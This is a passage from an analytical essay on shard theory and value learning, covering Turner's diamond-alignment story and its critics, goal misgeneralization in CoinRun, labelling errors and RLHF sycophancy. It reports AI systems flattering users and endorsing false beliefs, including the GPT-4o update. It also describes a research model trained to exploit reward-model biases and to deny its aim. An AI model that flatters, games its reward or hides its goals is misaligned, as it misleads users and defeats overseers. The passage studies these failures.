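Turner relies on starvation to protect the diamond-shard. In his story, the tasks get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning at chess and solving mazes, but each ends with a diamond. The diamond-shard therefore helps earn every reward and gets stronger each time, which leaves little for more advanced and alien concepts to explain. He says this gives the diamond concept "job security". For a similar reason, he expects the concept of reward, which the robot learns later, to gain only a weak hold.

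Starvation will protect whichever concept gains influence first, though, including "shiny thing" if the contrast trials fail. It also weakens whenever the agent starts to fail. If the robot meets a new kind of maze and takes the right path only half the time, the factor 1 − π is back at 0.5, and any concept that helps with mazes can gain influence quickly. Turner would answer that many concepts may gain some influence from mazes, but only the diamond concept gains it from every task. Another commenter on his essay found the protection plausible but was not sure it works that way, and suggested that the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing holding back the alien concepts.

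### Features that are easy to find

Contrast trials rely on a network dropping a proxy once the evidence favours something else. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested how far this holds for classifiers. They distinguished how often a feature indicates the right label (its predictivity) from how easily the network can extract it from the input (its availability).

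The researchers generated artificial data with two features: a "core" feature that gave the right answer 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up within the input, then compared each trained network's reliance on it with that of an ideal classifier. When the two features were equally reliable, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they could prefer it even though it was less reliable. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature produced this bias, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

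Simplicity also affected the bias. The researchers could bury a feature by passing it through layers of random nonlinear computation before combining it with the input, so that a network would have to undo those layers to recover it. The bias increased when they buried the core feature more deeply than the shortcut.

Networks without nonlinear units were relatively unbiased. The researchers proved, with some approximations, that a two-layer linear network has no bias towards availability, while a two-layer network with a common type of nonlinear unit favours the more available of two equally predictive features. The two-concept policy is also linear, and it leaned towards approval only because its first training situation never separated the concepts. In Hermann's data the features sometimes disagreed, and deep networks still relied on the shortcut. So a deep network may need many more contrast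 trials than the small policy did.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to recognise types of bird in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The bird itself indicated the right label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on those pictures improved when the researchers removed colour or patches from the backgrounds.

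*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the measurement to realistic datasets. It scores a feature's availability by how closely the feature lines up with the directions in which the network learns fastest, according to its neural tangent kernel. In the paper's theory, which starts from linear networks, those directions keep a larger influence after training has converged. If so, a shortcut's early advantage can persist through a long training run. The paper also tests the penalty from *Gradient Starvation* in a small experiment with four clusters of points. Adding the penalty moved the network's decision boundary to where training on squared error, another standard loss, would have put it, which suggests that the penalty can only help so much.

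All of these networks learned to classify from labelled examples rather than from rewards for actions, and most started from random weights, so the results apply to a language model in reinforcement training only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable where a proxy is easier to detect in a text than the intended concept. For example, the wording of an answer shows whether it sounds confident, but checking whether it is right may take pages of working.

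### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known examples in reinforcement learning come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They used PPO to train agents from scratch to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen.

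In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The training levels varied enormously in other ways, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

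*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests how little the coin mattered. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of them when tested. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent therefore probably ran into most of its coins by chance, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one test it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

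The other games tested different kinds of proxy. In one maze, the agent learned to approach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was following colour rather than shape, although both had predicted the reward perfectly in training. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. It trained where keys were scarce, and when the researchers made them plentiful, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests and still correlated with reward.

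They also found two proxies within one training system. In CoinRun, PPO's value function gave high estimates at the end wall whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy that sought the states the value function rated highest would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went through all 114 times it got there. The value function had learned to rate the wall highly, while the policy had learned to move right. A designer who inspected only the value function would therefore have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

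In the coin experiment, small changes to the training levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in testing. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

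*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives in search of a more reliable way to get such separating levels. The usual objective maximises the average reward over many randomly generated levels. The alternative minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets on a level and the most it could have got there.

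Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is away from the wall in only one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin on that level still averages 9.99, so training on the average barely penalises it. Its regret on that level is 10, so a training method that selects levels with high regret will keep returning to levels like it. The study shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when training only approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately achieves the regret objective. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on ordinary random levels, although they did not always find the policy that the theory describes.

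Unlike Turner's contrast set, regret does not require the designer to name the proxy in advance. But the level generator must be able to produce a case that separates the proxy from the goal, and the reward in that case must be correct. Both conditions can be easy to meet in a game, but they are harder to meet when the only available reward is a person's opinion of the result.

These games show that an agent can use its skills to pursue something that merely accompanies the reward, and that a few training cases that separate the two can often correct this. They don't show an agent that understands coins but doesn't care about them, because the CoinRun agents had no pretraining and nobody established that they had a coin concept in any useful sense. A pretrained model would begin with the intended concept, as Turner's robot does. That should help, because the model would not have to learn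 the concept while already earning rewards by pursuing the proxy.

### Whether the order of learning lasts

Turner's story depends on an early diamond-shard shaping what the network becomes much later. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that this would work in very large networks. The commenter argued that as networks grow, each update moves the weights less and training stays in a region where the loss is closer to linear, so the order of the updates matters less. But the commenter also noted that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might make the order matter more again.

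The commenter also asked why gradient descent would build on an existing shard when each step strengthens every input that would have contributed to the result. The commenter suggested that large networks may generalise well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses instead of settling on one. It seemed "too good to be true" that the quirks of learning order would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for it to fail, and that effective learning algorithms may well have such helpful properties, since some people seem to have them. He had also cited experiments in which networks of different designs learned the same examples in a similar order. Those results suggest that the order is predictable, but they don't show that it has a lasting effect.

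According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, if the order in which a network learns features affects the final result, a feature learned early can "screen off" later ones that would do the same job, and designers can achieve a lot by intervening early. If the order doesn't matter, the final network depends mainly on the data and on which solutions the architecture favours, and early interventions have little lasting effect.

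The two-concept policy gives some support to each side. If the helping concept starts with a weight of 1, as in the earlier example, nine rewarded actions without contrast trials cut the chance of helping despite disapproval from 73% to just under half. So the head start lasts for a while, but not through a long training run. If the contrast trials continue alongside the ordinary ones, the weights approach the same proportions wherever they started, and even a policy that began with a large weight on approval would end up relying on the helping concept.

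An early lead can last longer in a deep network, because the leading concept also shapes the features below it. But if the small policy is any guide, designers should rely least on the order in which concepts are learned when training is long, and should continue the contrast trials after the early stage that Turner describes. If they cannot separate a proxy from the intended concept, they would have little to rely on except the head start from pretraining.

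## Whether values attach to the thing or to the labeller's judgement of it

Contrast trials work only if the labeller can tell the objects apart. When a fake fools the labeller, the robot gets a reward, and the trial strengthens the "shiny thing" rule it should have weakened.

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this a fatal flaw in Turner's diamond story, although he thought most of the separate steps were right. Turner had originally written that a rule like "if diamond" would perfectly classify the trials, but Wentworth pointed out that this is true only if people label every trial correctly. If they make mistakes, a shard that tracks the labelling process will match the label wherever the diamond-shard does, and also in the cases the labeller got wrong. He expected reinforcement to strengthen that shard more than the diamond-shard, because cases where only the diamond-shard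 matches the label would hardly ever come up except by chance.

Suppose the labeller mistakes cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, for diamond. The two shards diverge only if the robot can distinguish the stones, a condition Turner mentioned in passing. If the imitation fools the robot too, its diamond concept is active as it approaches, and the reward strengthens that concept as usual. The problem therefore arises when the robot is better than the labeller at recognising diamonds, so the robot's knowledge can itself create the gap between knowing and caring.

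Yudkowsky had made a similar argument earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their answers includes those errors. In his view, a system that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them. The 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with a participant asking for an explanation of this last claim.

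In an earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth suggested that bad data might help. A network first learns a concept of human values through prediction, and then trains on feedback that is only a rough proxy for those values. If the feedback is noisy enough, the network can't work out how people produced it, and using its concept of human values remains the easiest way to score well. The noise has to be random, because repeated mistakes of the same kind would help the network model the labeller. The feedback also has to be good enough to point to the concept of human values, and Wentworth wasn't sure that any data could be both noisy enough and good enough. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working, assuming that prediction does produce a simple representation of human values.

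### What a network can learn about its labeller

Pope doubted that a network would learn the labelling process at all. He wrote that people, even neuroscientists, don't usually end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuitry, and that they learn the circuitry exists by reading about it, not by noticing a pattern in their rewards. He argued that any neural learner finds it extremely hard to infer a distant, hidden cause from its effects. A network will readily memorise the exceptions to a simple rule instead of switching to a more complex rule that explains them. When a learner does come up with a distant cause, it is usually the wrong one, built from ideas the learner already had, as when a religion blames an earthquake on an angry god.

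Wentworth partly accepted this and revised his argument. He now argued that even if the full labelling process is too complex to learn early on, people's mistakes usually follow simple patterns, and shards that exploit those patterns will be rewarded more. He compared this to an experiment in which an AI trained on human feedback learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper looked as if it was grasping the ball. An AI could learn that trick without any theory of the person watching.

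This shifted the dispute to which rule is easier for the network to build. Turner said that the robot already had a diamond concept from pretraining and had never encountered the labelling before, so an early update should simply connect the concept it had. Wentworth answered that each rule combines several concepts, like a sentence in the robot's internal language. "Approach diamonds" needs the diamond concept, the concept of approaching, and probably some idea of where the robot is. A rule that matches a simple error in the labels might be just as short. He also thought the robot might well already have the concept "diamonds, or fakes good enough to fool most people", since people use both in the same kinds of jewellery. Turner replied that he had always had such combinations of concepts in mind, and that the robot would have learned how to approach things from imitation.

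Wentworth's second version is stronger. Pope's examples show that learners rarely discover how their rewards are produced, but a learner can form a shard for things that look like diamonds without discovering this. Pope's point is also weaker for a language model, which already has concepts of what people find convincing.

Turner asked Wentworth which labelling mistakes worried him, and offered two examples. A labeller might reward the robot 99% of the time for approaching cut gems but only 90% of the time for uncut ones, or might be grumpy for the first five minutes and miss some rewards. Turner expected such mistakes, at worst, to make the robot somewhat more drawn to cut gems. Wentworth replied that in both examples the robot misses a reward it should have received, which is generally not very dangerous. The dangerous mistake is to reward something the designers don't want, such as approaching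 a convincing fake. Designers can add fakes to the contrast trials, but only fakes that the labeller can recognise, so the robot would still be rewarded for approaching the best ones.

Turner was still not very worried, because many rewards in his curriculum would come from other tasks, such as collecting diamonds in a video game or a text adventure. He also thought a shard for "what naive people would perceive as a diamond" would be relatively complex, and that the diamond-shard would leave little for it to learn from.

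### How much ten mistakes matter

The underlying disagreement was about how sharply labelling errors affect the result. Turner expected slightly worse labelling to produce a slightly weaker diamond-shard. He allowed for a few sudden jumps at the low end, where a very weak shard might not influence planning at all. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount it correctly predicts, so even a handful of mistakes would give much more weight to the shards that exploit them.

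Suppose people label 500 trials and make the same kind of mistake in 10 of them. A shard that tracks the mistakes matches all 500 labels, and the diamond-shard matches 490. If each extra match doubles a shard's weight, the error-tracking shard ends up 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as strong as the diamond-shard. If weight is proportional to the number of matches, the ratio is 500 to 490, or about 1.02 to 1. These numbers only illustrate the two assumptions. Neither Wentworth nor Turner had measured which is closer to what happens in a real network.

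The doubling rule resembles how an ideal forecaster would treat rival hypotheses, and Turner objected that reinforcement learning isn't forecasting. A reward doesn't supply the right answer to the network, so the result depends on which computations the update strengthens. He guessed that the effect of errors is linear, while a concept's disadvantage grows exponentially with its distance from the concepts the network already has. He added that exponential weighting would probably invalidate his account even if the labels had no errors.

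Wentworth later said that the exponential form was not obvious and that his argument didn't really depend on it. He thought any one of many conditions would be enough to produce an agent that cares about the proxy. For example, training might be long and varied, or so efficient that shards which don't fit the rewards perfectly die out. The proxy might be a more natural concept than the intended one, or shards might compete so that one with a small advantage wins everything.

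The first of these conditions is easy to check in a version of the two-concept policy. One concept is "this is a diamond" and the other is "the labeller will take this for a diamond", each with an activity of 1 if true and −1 if false. In 490 of the 500 trials the concepts agree, and the labeller rewards approaching diamonds and penalises approaching anything else. In the other 10, a fake fools the labeller, who rewards the policy for approaching it. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The table shows the average course of training, ignoring random variation between trials.

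| Passes through the 500 trials | Weight on "this is a diamond" | Weight on "the labeller will take this for a diamond" | Chance of approaching a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.49 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.09 | 4.78 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.97 | 7.22 | 99% |

When the policy meets a convincing fake, its choice depends on the gap between the two weights. Ordinary trials raise both weights equally, so only the fakes can widen the gap. Because fakes make up one trial in 50, the gap is still small after one pass, when the policy approaches real diamonds 99% of the time and fakes 62% of the time. By then the ordinary trials barely change the weights, but the fakes keep widening the gap until the policy approaches them almost every time.

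Neither weighting rule describes this policy. After 100 passes, the error-tracking concept has less than four times the weight of the diamond concept, far below 1,024 times, but the policy almost always does what the labeller mistakenly rewards. The result looks more like Turner's smooth relationship over a short run, while Wentworth's conclusion holds over a long run without any exponential weighting.

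The table also assumes that the policy represents the labeller's opinion as strongly as it represents diamonds, which Pope and Turner would dispute. If the labeller concept activates only half as strongly as the diamond concept, the diamond concept gains more influence early in training, and after one pass the policy approaches a fake only about one time in ten. It would still eventually learn to approach fakes, but only after much longer training.

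### Random errors and systematic ones

Experiments with language models support Turner's view for some kinds of error. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They grouped a model's answers into recurring patterns of reasoning and worked out how those patterns compete during training. The outcome depends on J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When J is above zero, the wrong patterns die out and the checker's errors mainly slow learning. When J is below zero, the wrong patterns take over. In programming tasks where the researchers added errors to the checker, the switch between these outcomes came at zero, as they had predicted.

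In the diamond example, the labeller favours the right action in 98% of trials and the wrong one in 2%, so J is 0.96. Because J is an average over all the trials, a high value can hide a group of trials where the labeller is consistently wrong. For the ten fakes alone, the labeller always favours the wrong action, so J is −1. A network that can recognise the fakes as a group can learn one rule for them and another for everything else. It would be much harder to learn a rule for the same ten mistakes if they were scattered at random.

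Critics of Yudkowsky's argument have also pointed to classifiers of handwritten digits, which can learn well from data with about twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label for a digit is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. With ten digits, twenty random labels include about two of each, so the correct digit gets about three labels and each wrong digit about two. The critics question why biased ratings would cause a catastrophe instead of slightly worse performance if networks can tolerate this many errors. One answer is that a very powerful system might need far better than the roughly 90% accuracy of such classifiers. A more basic problem is that the most common label for a convincing fake is the wrong one, so the condition isn't met.

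### One diamond-shard or many

Pope's other reply to Wentworth was that the diamond-shard and its error-tracking rival need not displace each other. He expected training to produce many shards, each based on a slightly different interpretation of what a diamond is. The agent would then prefer some diamonds to others. Labellers tend to think of diamonds as jewellery, for example, so the agent might prefer cut and polished stones to a giant slab of pure diamond.

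Soares predicted much the same when he listed stray goals such as glittering objects and cut stones, except that he thought the robot would end up pursuing these instead of diamonds. He also argued that rewarding a robot for walking up to diamonds wouldn't teach it to think, and that once the designers set it tasks that require thinking, the rewards would promote goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner didn't mind if some of the robot's values were about understanding the world.

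In the small policy, Turner's "in addition to" and Soares's "rather than" are both partly right. The weight on the diamond concept stays at about 2 from the first pass to the hundredth, so the labeller's opinion influences the policy in addition to that concept. But when the object is a fake, the policy follows the labeller's opinion rather than the diamond concept, which shows that a shard can survive training and still be outweighed when it conflicts with a stronger one.

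Soares doubted that a surviving diamond-shard would help much. He expected that if a powerful AI found the outcome that best satisfied its mixture of goals, it would fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why a strong diamond-shard wouldn't oppose a plan that led to no diamonds. They were partly judging the story against different targets. Soares pointed out that MIRI's original problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing. Turner wanted an AI that makes lots of diamonds, whatever else it cares about, and hadn't claimed to solve MIRI's problem.

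Wentworth asked why it mattered whether there was one shard or an ensemble. Turner answered that the more interests an agent contains, the more likely designers are to share some of them, provided the shards later bargain with one another. Wentworth thought this depended on very specific assumptions about intelligent shards. If the shards simply voted, he argued, a group of similar shards with enough combined weight would control the agent, leaving the rest with no influence. Even bargaining, he said, would help only if at least one shard matched what the designers intended. Otherwise some action would probably satisfy every shard and still be wrong, because the conditions that make one proxy fail tend to make others fail too.

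### Values that need not be exact

Turner thinks this worry relies on a mistaken idea of what values are. A person's liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small influences on their decisions. One makes them reach for a sweet in front of them, another makes them plan a trip to the shop when they're hungry, and another makes their mouth water when someone mentions sweets. If the last one disappeared, the person would still like sweets. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both can do well at school. On this view, a value only has to influence the decisions that actually come up, and it doesn't have to give the right answer in every imaginable case.

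He contrasts this with an agent whose only aim is a high score from some grader, using the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard. A child who cares about what she would evaluate as hard work will look for whatever plan she would rate highest, including plans that take advantage of her mistakes, so her judgement would have to be right about every plan the child could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for her mistakes.

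Turner gave Wentworth an example of how an imperfect value could still be safe. Suppose a quirk of the network makes the AI's diamond concept also activate strongly for plans that produce diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. An AI that searched for whatever activated the concept most would start growing bacteria. But Turner expects that an AI that chooses plans because they lead to diamonds would predict that this plan won't produce any, and so wouldn't pursue it.

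This works for the bacteria because the AI can recognise the quirk as a mistake about diamonds. It doesn't work if the labeller's errors have tied the AI's decisions to "looks like a diamond to people". A convincing fake satisfies that AI's values, so it has no mistake to notice. Byrnes made this objection to Turner, arguing that what the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole may be, to the AI, a clever new way of getting what it values, because its concept of "diamond" can differ from the programmer's. He thought Turner's approach hides the conflict without removing it. After they talked, Turner attributed part of the disagreement to unclear writing and explained that he was objecting to agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output, not to all agents that evaluate their plans.

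Turner wrote that someone who values sweets could lose many of the small influences that make up that value, or have them at different strengths, and still value sweets, but that if flowers replaced sweets in all of them, the person would have a strange flower-value instead. His argument therefore allows a value to vary a good deal in how strongly and how often it acts, but much less in what it is about. Systematic labelling errors can change what a value is about.

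Turner asked Wentworth for a concrete case in which many imperfect shards fail together, and a good fake diamond seems to be one. It glitters, is cut like a jewel, sits in a ring and has the labeller's approval, so shards tied to any of these features would favour it. Suppose nine equally strong shards vote on whether something is a diamond, and each is wrong about 10% of objects. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about roughly one object in 1,100. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong about one in ten, no better than a single shard. Pope's ensemble would be closer to the second case wherever its shards learned from the same labeller's mistakes. To reject the fake, it would need at least one shard that responds to something fakes lack, such as a diamond's composition, and that has enough influence to outvote the rest.

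Turner accepted part of this. He told Wentworth that reliably grading the situations an AI actually meets in training is not at all trivial, and that designers quite probably have to do it. He rejected the far harder demand that the grading be right for everything the AI could imagine. With diamonds, designers could meet the easier demand by having a laboratory test each stone before giving a reward.

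## Human approval as the proxy

Turner has described how a wish for approval might grow in his own mind. He logs in to a website and sees that his friend John has complimented one of his posts, which gives him a reward. By default he might think it feels good because John complimented him. If credit assignment strengthens that thought, he becomes a little more likely to act in ways that make John and other people approve of him.

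Turner tries to prevent this by focusing on the thinking that earned the praise. He reminds himself that he spent the spring thinking carefully and then explained his ideas clearly. He also recalls that when one of Pope's claims puzzled him, he stopped to ask whether it was true. He hopes the reward will strengthen those habits instead. He calls the practice a hunch and admits he has no tight argument that attention redirects credit this way.

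A language model in policy gradient training can't use this remedy, because its updates depend on what it represented while writing the answer, before the answer was scored. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the score usually rewards that reasoning too, so training can reinforce a line like "the user will love this" along with a line about the facts.

In Turner's diamond story, the robot develops only a weak approval-shard, active mainly around people, in situations like those of early training. Human approval caused few of the robot's rewards, so it seldom thought about earning approval, and rewards seldom strengthened such thinking. But for a chatbot trained on human ratings, approval accompanies nearly every reward, and nearly every conversation involves a person. By Turner's reasoning, the chatbot should develop a strong approval-shard.

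The same theory also supports the opposite prediction. To explain a drug's side effects, a model has to represent the drug, its effects and what the person needs to know throughout its answer, but it may hardly represent whether the person will like that answer. If it predicts about the same approval for every answer it tries, the updates to that prediction will largely cancel out, like those for compliments that don't affect the score. If the better-rated answers are usually more accurate and useful, accuracy and usefulness gain influence instead.

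The two predictions differ when the truth is unwelcome. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model can't both agree and be right, so the exchange becomes an unintended contrast trial. The raters' preferences determine which concept the trial reinforces.

### What ratings reward when the user is wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually show people pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores answers during training in place of people. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

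In an idealised version of training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. After training, it will agree 41% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 4. A model that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach about 7% even with β at 4, so good knowledge before the ratings begin gives some protection.

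The direction of the change depends on the reward model, which depends on how people compare agreeing answers with correcting ones. Agreeing answers don't necessarily score higher just because most raters prefer them, since the standard method averages log-odds, which give strong preferences extra weight. For example, raters might choose an agreeing answer over each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but choose a tenth, unusually good correction over it 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins most of the comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average. A few excellent corrections can therefore outweigh many mildly flattering answers, provided the model sometimes writes such corrections.

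To test real reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest.

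Picking the best of several answers doesn't change any weights, so this test can't show which concept training would strengthen. The rival prediction does hold for most of these prompts, where answers that corrected the user scored higher. On the rest, the reward model makes the same kind of mistake as the labeller who rewards convincing fakes. If a model can tell when raters would prefer to leave a user's mistake uncorrected, it can learn to correct some users and humour others.

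Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that ratings will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since that person may share the misconception and prefer to see it confirmed. ChatGPT users rate responses to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

OpenAI used data from those buttons in an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the button data had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting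 sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials did not detect the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness and released the update because its test results were positive. The episode fits the prediction that more weight on users' approval produces more pleasing and less honest answers. It wasn't a controlled experiment, though, because OpenAI made several changes at once, and the chatbot's memory feature made the effect stronger.

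### Whether the model registers the mistake

A model might agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the user has persuaded it, or it might agree while still representing the statement as false. Only the second case would be a gap between knowing and caring. Researchers have looked for this gap inside open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect and alter.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares how models process the same question with and without a user's opinion, and finds that the shift towards the user's answer appears in the late layers. The researchers then copied a model's activity at a critical layer from the plain version of a question into the version with the opinion. In a Llama model, this cut sycophancy by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised sycophancy to 47% on questions where the user had given no opinion.

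Models can drift towards the user's answer during long reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), researchers trained small predictors to estimate, from a model's activity at the end of each sentence, how strongly it favoured the right answer over the user's wrong one. The predictors explained 74% of the variation in this preference in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model. The preference can therefore be detected before the model answers, but a model could favour a wrong answer because it has come to believe it, rather than to please the user.

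The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which studied twelve models from five companies. Pandey ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, by how much their output changed between true and false cases in two tests. In one test, a user stated a right or wrong opinion, and in the other, the model read separate true and false statements. The top of the two lists overlapped by 40–87%, with a median of 67%, while chance would have produced an overlap of about one head. Much the same small set of heads seems to register that something is false, whether or not a user believes it.

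Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The rate at which it agreed with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging separate statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads had been helping the model resist mistaken users, and it could still judge facts without them.

Training can change how often a model gives in while leaving this signal in place. Meta made Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model with different later training. The first agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and the second 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, cutting it by 93% in one and 46% in the other. A detector trained on the sycophancy signal still recognised false statements about as well as before. In shard theory's terms, training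 changed the concept's influence on the answer while leaving the concept itself roughly the same.

Pandey concludes that these models notice the error and agree anyway. The measurements support this on average, but they compare prompts with mistaken users to prompts with correct ones, and Gemma corrected most of the mistaken users. So they don't establish that the error signal was present each time a model agreed with a mistaken user, or identify what outweighed it. When Pandey tested agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is false, many of the same heads were involved but carried a different signal.

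### Whether approval is what outweighs it

If a model agrees with people to win their approval, it should agree less when they will never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on two OpenAI and two Anthropic models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They used multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence in which the user favoured a plausible wrong option. The instructions said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it.

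The user's suggestion moved the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both conditions. The models hadn't ignored the instructions. The researchers checked this by asking them who would receive the answer and by giving them a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see it.

The models also adopted the same wrong claim far more often when it came from a credible source (a professor, textbook or lookup tool) than when it came from a user. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the source more often. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that giving in on facts is mostly an excess of a useful behavior, updating on information in the prompt.

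The researchers found a similar link inside two smaller open models. They selected 1,000 weights using only examples of sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less, but also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When they repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same.

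This counts against the idea that these models predict what will please a user and answer accordingly, at least on factual questions. One weakness of the test is that both sets of instructions said only accuracy would affect the score, which may have made approval less relevant in both. Still, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party. The researchers also found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces flattery or uncritical emotional support, the behaviour conspicuous in GPT-4o.

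If raters approve when a model goes along with what people tell it, the model could develop a shard that responds to claims in the prompt without representing approval at all, just as the baby comes to value juice and not the sugar circuit. The model would still have the wrong motive and would act on it whether or not anyone was watching, but a designer who searched only for a wish to please would miss that motive.

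### Models trained to please a reward model

Anthropic has deliberately built models that aim to please a scorer. In 2025, its researchers trained one to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams try to uncover its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model.

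In the first stage, the model was trained only to predict the text of invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. They claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The model learned what reward models supposedly favor, but at this stage it received no reward for acting on it.

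Next, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and counted how many of the biases each answer exploited. They trained the model to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. They held out five biases from this stage and filtered out examples where those biases could apply. A final stage taught the model to deny its aim, after which it almost never confessed.

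DPO made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often too. A collection of separate habits would not explain this. The model had apparently tied its behaviour to something more general, such as "what reward models like", and used its knowledge from the documents to work out what that required. In one conversation before the final stage, it told a user that these biases don't reflect what people actually want.

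When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter let through some answers where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so imitation taught the model not to exploit those biases. DPO learns from the difference between good and bad answers, which here was mostly whether they exploited biases. Turner's contrast trials also rely on such differences, but in this case the contrast strengthened the proxy.

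A harder test used biases that weren't in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, to a reward model or to another source, such as a mathematician. The model then answered a question about a different article, and the researchers checked whether it followed the preference more often when the source was a reward model. Training widened this difference by 11 percentage points in an Anthropic model from the Haiku series but hardly changed it in Llama.

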